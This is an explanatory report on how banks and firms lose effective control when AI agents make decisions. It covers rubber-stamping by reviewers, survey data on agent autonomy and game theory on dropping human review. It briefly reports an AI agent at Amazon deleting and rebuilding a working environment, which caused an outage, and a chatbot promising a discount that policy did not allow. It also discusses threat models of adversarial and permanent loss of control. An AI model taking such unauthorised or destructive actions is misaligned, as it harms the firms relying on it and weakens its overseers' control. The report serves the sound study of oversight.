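# Loss of human control when AI runs banking, companies and essential production

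## What does it mean to lose control of a bank, a company or a mine?

Banks, manufacturers, mining companies and farms have long used computers to advise their staff. Some now also let AI systems make decisions and carry them out. An AI agent, also called agentic AI, is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Delegation means giving another party the authority to make or carry out decisions. Every large organisation depends on it, since no bank's directors could read all its loan applications. Loss of control begins when the people who delegated can no longer find out what the system is deciding, change its decisions, or take back the authority to make them.

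People can lose control of a bank without any change in their legal rights. Suppose a bank's credit committee meets for two hours a week. It used to consider 20 loan applications at each meeting, spending six minutes on each, and all its members had spent years as loan officers. The bank then buys an AI system that collects the documents, estimates the chance of default and drafts a recommendation. The system sends the committee 400 applications a week, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The older members retire, and their successors have never assessed a borrower without the system's help. The bank's rules still allow the committee to refuse any loan, but it refuses none because no member can tell which ones to refuse.

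The committee still has formal authority (the legal or contractual right to decide) but no longer has effective control, which is the practical ability to know what is being decided, change it, and take the decision back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what reviewers need for their approval to be meaningful: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. The committee has lost the first three, and without them the ability to refuse is of little use.

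The committee is invented, but something similar happened at Starbucks in South Korea in May 2026. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company advertised a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre with a slogan that many people read as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. A generative AI tool allegedly wrote the slogan. Seven people took the campaign through a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later, without any approval.

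A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as a credit committee does with loans. It has a human on the loop when it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a mine supervisor follows driverless trucks on a screen and can stop them with a button. Both terms describe the person's place in the process, and a person in either place may or may not have effective control.

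### A model of who really decides

Economists had a theory of this kind of loss of control before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who investigates the options and recommends one. "Real authority" means effective control over the decision, which goes to whoever has the information.

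The options all look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad for the superior that she would rather do nothing than choose without information. Both she and the subordinate investigate. She learns what every option is worth with probability E, and he does with probability e. If the superior knows, she chooses her favourite whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, so he in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e. If neither knows, no option is chosen.

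She approves a proposal she can't judge because refusing would earn her nothing, while his favourite is worth something to her on average. If her own best option is worth B to her, his favourite is worth αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their aims agree. Her expected return, before the cost of her own investigation, is then EB + (1 − E)eαB. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible for her even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, though that bias would make matters worse.

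Now put the credit committee in the superior's place and the AI system in the subordinate's, and fix e at 0.9.

| | Committee informed 80% of the time (E = 0.8) | Committee informed 10% of the time (E = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee makes its own choice | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| System in effect decides | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Nobody knows enough, no loan | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Return to the bank if α = 0.9 | 0.96B | 0.83B |
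| Return to the bank if α = 0.3 | 0.85B | 0.34B |

The system's share of the decisions rises from 18% to 81% without any change in the rules. The effect on the bank's return depends on α. At 0.9 the return falls by about an eighth, which a bank might accept in exchange for a smaller payroll. At 0.3 it falls by more than half. A committee with 18 seconds per file has little chance of finding out what α is. AI researchers call the problem behind a low α misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it want. An example would be a lending system that its developer had trained to maximise the number of loans approved.

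The model also explains why people who are pleased with their system tend to lose control of it. A superior who goes from never being informed to always being informed gains (1 − αe)B, because she would have earned αeB from her subordinate's recommendations anyway. That gain is 0.75B when α and e are both 0.5, but only 0.19B when both are 0.9, so the better the subordinate, the less she gains by checking him. Overload and urgency also weaken her control. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior in a hurry is more likely to approve recommendations without examining them properly.

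Holding e fixed is a simplification, since in the full model a human subordinate puts in less effort when his boss is likely to overrule him. A busier boss therefore gets more initiative from her staff, and she could end up better or worse off overall. The result that an uninformed superior approves everything also assumes that the subordinate's favourite option would never seriously harm her. If one of the options would, she can withhold approval until he rules it out with evidence she can verify.

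### When the subordinate is an AI system

Software analyses every file whether or not anyone is likely to overrule it, so the assumption of fixed effort, e, fits an AI system better than a person. Overloading the committee therefore brings the bank no extra initiative, and its only gain is the savings.

The speed and volume that overload the committee also weaken the usual remedies for an untrustworthy subordinate. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Incentives are the clearest case. In the 1997 model, a large enough bonus makes the subordinate recommend the superior's favourite every time. A human loan officer also has a career to protect and can be taken to court. An AI system has no salary or career to lose and bears no legal liability, so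 any penalty has to fall on the people and firms around it.

If the committee can't follow how the system reached a recommendation, demanding evidence gets it another output that it can't check. The system may also choose what the committee sees. For example, a committee asked to choose between lending at 7% and lending at 8% may never consider whether to lend at all. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI advice, and concludes that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval.

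However, somebody can rewrite an AI system's objective, while a bank can't rewrite a loan officer's ambitions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) concludes from this that an agent with no ambition of its own is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. If that is right, the control that the committee lost may well have gone to other people, perhaps a small configuration team or an outside supplier, who have no formal authority over lending and whom nobody thinks to supervise.

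The organisation can also influence how attentive its people remain. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel" and reports on a model of it. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans consider an employer who can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choice may be closer to what the employer wants, but the person needs a reason to learn what the options are worth. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to leave the decision with the person and to spend less on making the AI reliable. A bank that wants a committee capable of refusing loans may therefore have to let it make some real decisions.

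### Accidents, dependence and permanent loss

The severity of a loss of control depends largely on what it takes to undo it. Sometimes it is an accident that people soon correct. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy did not allow. In December 2025, according to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent at Amazon's cloud-computing business deleted and rebuilt a working environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Both firms could see what had gone wrong and still had people who could deal with it.

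Dependence is harder to undo. The organisation could take the work back, but it has given up its manual fallback, the staff, skills and procedures needed to keep operating without the system. The payments company Klarna partly did this. It reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and it cut back on hiring. Quality then dropped, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the company had gone too far, and it began to recruit again. Klarna could fix the problem by hiring, but that might take longer for a bank that had dismissed its last experienced credit analysts.

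One version of Aghion and Tirole's model fits dependence well. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost c. She does so only when the gain from reversing it exceeds c, so she lets some decisions stand that she knows are wrong. The credit committee went along with the system because it knew too little to judge its decisions, but a dependent firm can be fully informed and still go along. As c rises, fewer of the system's mistakes are worth correcting.

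Permanent loss means that nobody can ever take control back. For a single company, this can happen through an ordinary bankruptcy, and other companies fill the gap. For a whole society, it would mean AI systems running things permanently outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. It also notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

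The published scheme closest to this three-way division is in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which places 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity and persistence. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, and "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The scheme ranks harmful events because its focus is national security, so it would give little weight to a bank that can't operate without its AI system but hasn't yet been harmed by that dependence.

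None of these losses requires an AI that seeks power. A fault or a badly chosen objective is enough to cause an accident. Owners become dependent on a system because using it brings savings, and this can happen even when the system does exactly what they asked. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial loss of control, where an AI intentionally undermines people, from accidental loss of control, which arises from overdependence or from systems that interact too fast for anyone to oversee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passively ceding control as losing it. Stix and colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions" could cause a loss of control even if researchers completely solved misalignment.

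The case for permanent loss is weaker. Gruetzemacher classes accidental loss of control as extremely costly to reverse, not impossible. The argument that people could lose control permanently without a hostile AI rests mainly on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them. Unlike accidents and dependence, gradual disempowerment has no known cases.

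### Control of the system, or of what it is for

Researchers don't agree on what "control" means. Stix and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be, whether what is lost is control or only oversight, and whether people could ever get it back. Most of the definitions concern control *of the AI*. Chin and colleagues think this is the wrong starting point, because people care about things like a reliable food supply, and constraining an AI system is at best a means to that.

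One definition of control is the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable and wouldn't come about anyway, or "set and get goals" for short. To have this ability, an organisation must be able to choose and change its goals. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to respond to the range of conditions it faces, which the cybernetics literature calls requisite variety. Finally, the goals of its parts, whether people or machines, must fit its own.

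On this view, people may keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling the AI. In the paper's example, a shepherd with a dog doesn't command each sheep, yet the flock goes where the shepherd wants. A delivery company doesn't steer its trucks either. Sometimes people even have to give up control at a lower level to have it at a higher one, as with skilled staff who do worse work under close supervision. So the credit committee's troubles aren't enough to tell us whether *the bank* has lost control. If the directors set a ceiling on defaults, have someone test a sample of the loans, and can tighten the rules or stop lending when the sample looks bad, they may be in control of their lending without reading any of the files.

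Under the same definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts that have to sort through large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence are worse at reaching sound verdicts, even though no AI has replaced the judges.

This definition improves on asking only whether someone can restrain the machine, but it is very broad. A company that misses its targets in a recession has lost some control under it, even if the company uses no AI, and the paper accepts that loss of control in this sense has long existed. The definition also leaves "plausibly" and "reliably" to be judged in context, so two inspectors could disagree about the same bank. A narrower test, and an easier one to apply, is whether people can know what the system is deciding, change it and take it back.

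Keeping control of an AI system depends partly on seeing the results of its decisions. A mine manager can find out within a shift how much ore the trucks have moved, but a lender may wait years for bad loans to default. In the meantime, the system keeps approving more of them by the same rule.

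## Why do firms hand decisions to AI, and how many have they handed over?

Few banks have handed lending to an AI agent, but many use agents for other work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% were using agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% further along. Use was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). Four of the five most common uses of AI of any kind were back-office jobs such as process automation, and only 14% of the firms saw AI as transformational for their strategy. The firms volunteered to take part and described their own progress, so the share of the industry using agentic AI is probably lower.

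The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, finds in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks are quickly building AI into their operations and risk management. They remain more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in the front office, the part of a bank that deals with customers and markets, because the stakes are higher and an AI system's decisions are difficult to explain.

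### Using agents and letting them decide

The clearest figures on what agents may do come from a 2024 survey of UK firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Of the firms' AI uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*.

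The two regulators published another survey in October 2026, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of them had deployed agents, and the same share used agents to support decisions. Of the 105 firms, 46% used agents that act within preset rules, and 22% used agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. At most 9% had agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to have them within the coming year.

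The two figures of 2% measure different things, so they don't show whether anything changed between the surveys. The 2024 figure is a share of uses, and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, about two out of 105. The 2026 survey counts a firm once whether it has one autonomous agent or a thousand, even though the ten largest users of AI among the respondents had 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The results describe the firms that took part, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, so they may not hold for the whole sector.

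A bigger problem is that these categories are based on who has formal authority to decide. The credit committee with 18 seconds per file would count as a user of "decision support" because its members still approve every loan. So would a committee that studies each recommendation and often rejects it. The 80% may include both kinds of committee, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them. The categories can also overstate how much firms have handed over. An agent that blocks a card after five wrong PINs acts without approval, but people made that decision when they wrote the rule, and they can change it.

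Other surveys give much higher figures for autonomy. The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms had given the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports the results of a survey in which the research firm FT Longitude asked 300 bank executives about autonomous decisions in credit and risk. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey.

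Most of the figures for companies in general come from firms that sell AI or advice about it. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes the largest survey, in which the research company Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 managers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consultancy and the research firm Oxford Economics. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) put similar questions to more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, according to a Russian news report, Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

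| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA (DIGIT) | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| FT Longitude (EconoTimes) | AI already makes autonomous decisions in credit or risk at scale | 10% |
| TCS (Sostav) | Agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's approval | 10% |
| EY | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
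| Vanson Bourne (Help Net Security) | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
| Cloud Security Alliance (CIO Dive) | Agents have autonomy of some kind | 58% (93% of 62%) |

Much of the spread comes from the wording, because fewer firms report giving agents a power when the question describes it more exactly. An executive could truthfully tell EY that agents "make or approve material business decisions" because one agent approves refunds. The shares fell by half when EY asked about specific acts, with 21% of respondents letting agents initiate financial transactions and 19% letting them sign and execute contracts.

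In *An agentic bank?*, the reporters Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn that claims of AI adoption should be taken with "a pinch of salt", because the industry has neither a clear definition nor a way to gauge the return. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 55% of financial firms, and 76% of the large ones, had difficulty measuring the value of their AI.

Banks' older systems are another reason for doubt. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* describes a March 2026 survey of 150 innovation leaders at UK banks by the software supplier SaaScada. Only 31% were using any type of AI in core operations or decisions, and around four in ten still relied heavily on manual work for tasks such as standing orders and daily interest. SaaScada sells replacements for those old systems, so it has a reason to stress their faults. But a study for the Hong Kong Academy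 of Finance, reported in HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, also found little use of agents, with 13% of financial institutions using them and another 56% planning to.

These figures suggest that most large financial firms have tried agents, a large minority let them carry out routine actions within rules, and perhaps one in ten or fewer let them make important financial decisions alone. This may change, as 76% of the bank executives in the FT Longitude survey expected AI to make credit or risk decisions autonomously at scale within five years.

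### Cost, speed, trust and lost skills

Firms mostly expect AI to save them money. In the Cambridge survey, 73% of financial firms named greater efficiency as a benefit they expected by 2030, making it the top answer. So far, 40% reported higher profits from AI and 43% reported no change. A board that can't measure what its own AI is worth may look at what its rivals are doing instead. The Financial Stability Board lists the wish to strengthen a competitive position among the main reasons for adoption.

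Speed may matter more to firms than cost. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs the AI company Taktile, argues in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) that people confuse the benefits of AI with cost savings. In his view, the advantage is that a small business can get an answer to its loan application in five minutes instead of 14 days. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but simple arithmetic supports his point. If a credit committee meets once a week, an application waits an average of three and a half days for review, however fast the system prepared the file. Once the analysis takes minutes, nearly all of the remaining delay comes from human review.

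In a survey of 1,667 executives by IBM and Oxford Economics, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Of the managers Vanson Bourne surveyed, 87% wanted faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% thought their company needed more effective ways to approve, monitor and control AI. It is hard to make checks both faster and more effective when they depend on people reading files.

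Firms trust a system more as it does well, but they tend to start it on easy work. In EY's survey, 83% of organisations used agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching documents, and 60% used them for tasks involving customers. A good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a system will do on harder ones. Suppose that 98% of a lender's applications are routine, and that its system judges 99% of these correctly but only 70% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.4%, and a manager who sees only that number has good reason to trust it. If a recession then makes 30% of applications unusual, accuracy falls to 90.3%, and the system makes about six times as many mistakes per hundred applications. By then the lender may rely on it completely. This is an example of wrong-way risk, where a risk is greatest when exposure to it is greatest.

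Delegation is hard to stop once a firm, such as a lender, has lost the skilled staff who could make the decisions manually. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions named the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators. The effect on jobs is still small, however. Over the previous three years, 13% of financial firms had seen job losses from AI and the same share had seen gains, although 24% expected a net reduction by 2030.

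### Adoption by stealth

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that keeping AI in an advisory role won't work, even if firms and regulators know about these dangers. They have in mind central banks and financial regulators, most of which prefer to adopt AI slowly.

They argue that the authorities are under pressure to use AI because private firms use it to find ways around the rules, and a supervisor without it falls behind in what they describe as an arms race. AI also does well at everyday supervision, where data is plentiful, the rules rarely change and mistakes do little harm. So the authorities start using it for advice. It performs better and costs less than the alternative, and staff begin using it for higher-level work without anyone having decided to put it in charge. In time the authorities come to trust it and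 depend on it. Once AI is their only source of advice, they may have to accept its recommendations, which in effect makes it the decision-maker.

Extending the use of AI from everyday supervision to crises is the most dangerous step. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in about one year in 43, and each crisis differs from the last in its details. An AI system could therefore advise a central bank well for decades without facing a crisis, which is when the bank most needs good advice. Danielsson and Uthemann expect such a system to give confident answers even where it has almost no relevant data.

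This reasoning also applies to commercial banks, which face more pressure to cut costs than central banks do. But a commercial bank can also lose money or face penalties when its system makes bad loans, so it has a reason to keep checking the system. The surveys so far only partly support Danielsson and Uthemann's forecast. Among the 130 regulators in the Cambridge study, 48% were still exploring AI or weren't using it, so most authorities are far from letting AI decide for them. The small share of broadly autonomous agents at UK firms also suggests that firms have remained cautious so far.

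But a survey of official permissions would miss stealth adoption, because the staff keep the right to decide and the firm goes on reporting that AI only gives advice. Better evidence comes from how people use AI in practice. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of managers believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable, 31% reported unapproved tools, and 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, and added that "blocking access doesn't work". These are managers' impressions. They show that employees can delegate work to AI without any decision by the company's directors, but not that AI has taken over high-level decisions.

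### A game between two lenders

Competition can push firms to drop human review even when all of them would prefer to keep it. In the following example, two lenders, A and B, each decide whether people will review the AI system's loan decisions before they take effect. The numbers are invented and show annual profits in millions.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 14 |
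| **A drops review** | A earns 14, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If only one of two competing lenders drops human review of loan decisions, it saves on staff and answers applicants sooner, so it takes customers from its rival. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, and both make more bad loans.

If B keeps review, A earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. Dropping review is therefore better for A whatever B does, and economists call such a choice dominant. B faces the same numbers, so both drop review and earn 8 each, although they could have earned 10 each by keeping it. Either one would earn only 6 if it brought review back alone.

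Now suppose any lender that drops review must pay a charge of 5. If B keeps review, A earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 6 by keeping it and 3 by dropping it. Each lender now earns more by keeping review whatever the other does, so both keep it, earn 10 and avoid the charge.

Dropping review earns a lender an extra 4 if its rival keeps review, but only 2 if its rival has dropped it. A charge below 2 therefore changes nothing, and a charge above 4 makes both lenders keep review. With a charge of 3, each lender does best by doing the opposite of its rival. If B keeps review, A earns 11 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it, but if B drops review, A earns 5 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. A regulator who sets the charge at 3 is therefore likely to find that one lender keeps review and the other drops it.

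Real lenders compete year after year, which might let them keep review without any charge. Suppose each lender keeps review as long as its rival does, and drops it for good once the rival has dropped it. A lender that drops review first earns 14 for one year and 8 in every later year, instead of 10 every year. If it values next year's profit at a fraction d of this year's, keeping review is at least as profitable when 10 ≥ 14(1 − d) + 8d, which means when d is at least two thirds. Any reasonably patient lender meets that condition. But each lender must also be able to see whether the other still reviews its loans, and from outside, a committee that approves everything looks much like one that reads the files. The arrangement is also more fragile with dozens of lenders, since any one of them can lead the others to drop review.

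### Is human review really a net cost?

The game assumes that a lender always earns more by dropping review, which may be false. Whether it does depends partly on how good the system is. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the gain from always being informed falls from 0.75B with a mediocre subordinate to 0.19B with a good one, where B is what the superior's best option is worth to her. If the AI system is the subordinate, a review department that keeps the bank fully informed at a cost of 0.4B would pay for itself with a mediocre system but lose money with a good one. Review is therefore more likely to lose money when the system is good. A bank that sees the system do well on easy loans may also believe that review loses money.

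Customers may prefer firms that have people review decisions. The FCA's *AI consumer research* found that consumers are less willing to use AI for their finances the more autonomy it has, and that current users mostly have it summarise, explain and compare things. But the research covered AI tools that consumers use themselves, and they may care less about what happens inside a lender. A business owner who says that human review matters might still take an automated loan that arrives in five minutes.

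Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more to cover lenders that don't review loan decisions, but there is little sign of this yet. The FCA recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), but that insurance covers cyber-attacks and doesn't reward lenders for checking loans.

The evidence on regulators is stronger. According to Mondaq, the FCA will probably ask more of firms as they give AI more autonomy, while parts of its guidance may matter less to firms whose AI has limited autonomy and extensive human involvement. Legal 500 reports that the FCA also holds senior managers personally responsible for AI systems and plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. These requirements work like the charge in the game, but their cost in money is unknown, so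 it is unclear whether they are enough to change a lender's choice.

In EY's survey, only 6% of the organisations reported that they could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their AI agents. Of these, 64% named savings of time or cost among the most valuable results of using agents, compared with 39% of the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that control costs money. EY notes that it is a correlation, and well-run organisations may simply be better at both things. More importantly, the controls in question aren't human review of each decision. Good monitoring seems to go along with more delegation, since 54% of the organisations with these controls were willing to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others.

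Some firms would like to replace review with controls of this sort. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings the Bank held in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers suggested emphasizing testing, monitoring and limits on the effects AI systems can have more. They also questioned whether a human in the loop still makes sense with agentic AI. If they are right, a lender could stop reviewing individual loans and keep effective control, and the loss from 10 to 8 in the game would shrink or disappear. But many firms haven't built these controls. In the 2026 UK survey, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

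A lender could also collect the reward for human review, or escape the charge, by paying a few people to approve whatever the system recommends. Customers and regulators can easily find out that a lender employs reviewers, but not how many bad loans those reviewers stop.

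## Can a human reviewer stop an AI system's bad decisions?

To stop a bad decision, a reviewer needs enough information to recognize it, time to use that information, authority to overrule the system, and a reason to disagree. She has a reason to disagree if catching a mistake benefits her, or at least doesn't harm her. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list but adds self-control. Boredom alone can undermine self-control, since few people can watch an uneventful screen for hours without their minds wandering.

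### How each of the four can fail

A wrong recommendation from an AI system can mislead even a trained reviewer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians given error-free recommendations. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians given flawed recommendations would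 have done better with none.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would probably not keep using a system that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. But in a firm, much as in the experiment, people come to trust the system before they encounter its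 mistakes.

Lack of time makes reviewers more likely to defer to an AI system, because agreeing is usually less work than objecting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. A bank adds this kind of effort to its lending decisions if a loan officer can approve with one click but has to write an explanation to refuse.

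Reviewers can also have formal authority to override a system but be penalized for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, as a principle of good oversight, that overriding a system should not hurt a reviewer's career under a throughput metric. A reviewer who must clear 400 files a week and stops to investigate 40 of them will miss her target, whatever she finds. Reviewers with no real choice may also feel detached from the result. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system whose drone crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how they felt, not how well they did the job, but a firm that wants vigilant reviewers should not want them to feel detached.

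### Bank staff who knew that the AI was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist an AI system after being told that it could lead them to discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people stand in for job applicants and borrowers. They added up numbers for five minutes, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much of it to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

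Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a fair model and some had a generic one. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the discriminatory models as readily as the fair ones. They had somewhat favoured women without AI, but favoured men when they used the generic models. Yet they followed neither kind of model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A bank with reviewers like these loses good advice and is still exposed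 to the system's bias.

The participants' motives help explain this result. They had the information and authority to disagree with the AI, but little reason to do so over fairness. In follow-up interviews, they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that professionals often put company interests ahead of fairness and need clearer guidance on when to override.

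### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to human review of AI decisions. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

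The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI outperformed people, it fell 0.54 short of the AI. One group of researchers used the same experimental design for two quite different tasks:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
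| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust AI. This is a problem for firms because they have most reason to hand over the decisions that AI makes better than their staff do, and human review tends to make the results of those decisions worse.

The pattern holds for newer AI. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and extract data from 420 papers on generative AI. Across the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, humans and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

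There are good reasons to doubt that this applies to every loan committee. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of 30 trials in which nobody told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Studies that explained the AI's output but gave no feedback showed a clear loss (−0.31), while those that gave both tended to show a gain (0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so the difference may have another cause. If feedback is what matters, a lender would struggle to provide it, because its reviewers may wait years to learn which loans went bad.

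Many participants also had little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts working on tasks that fitted their jobs, and where other studies found the bias under those conditions, it was much weaker. But planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan and the radiologists, who were experts doing familiar work.

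At least one safeguard has worked in a randomized trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 physicians, with errors planted in three of six recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). They did better because they knew which recommendations to check, and that depends on the other models not making the same mistake as ChatGPT.

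Evidence from real clinics is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians had copied an AI system's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely tell notes written with the AI's help from notes written without it. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying blindly, but it doesn't show how many serious errors they would have caught.

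### Why reviewers learn to stop overriding

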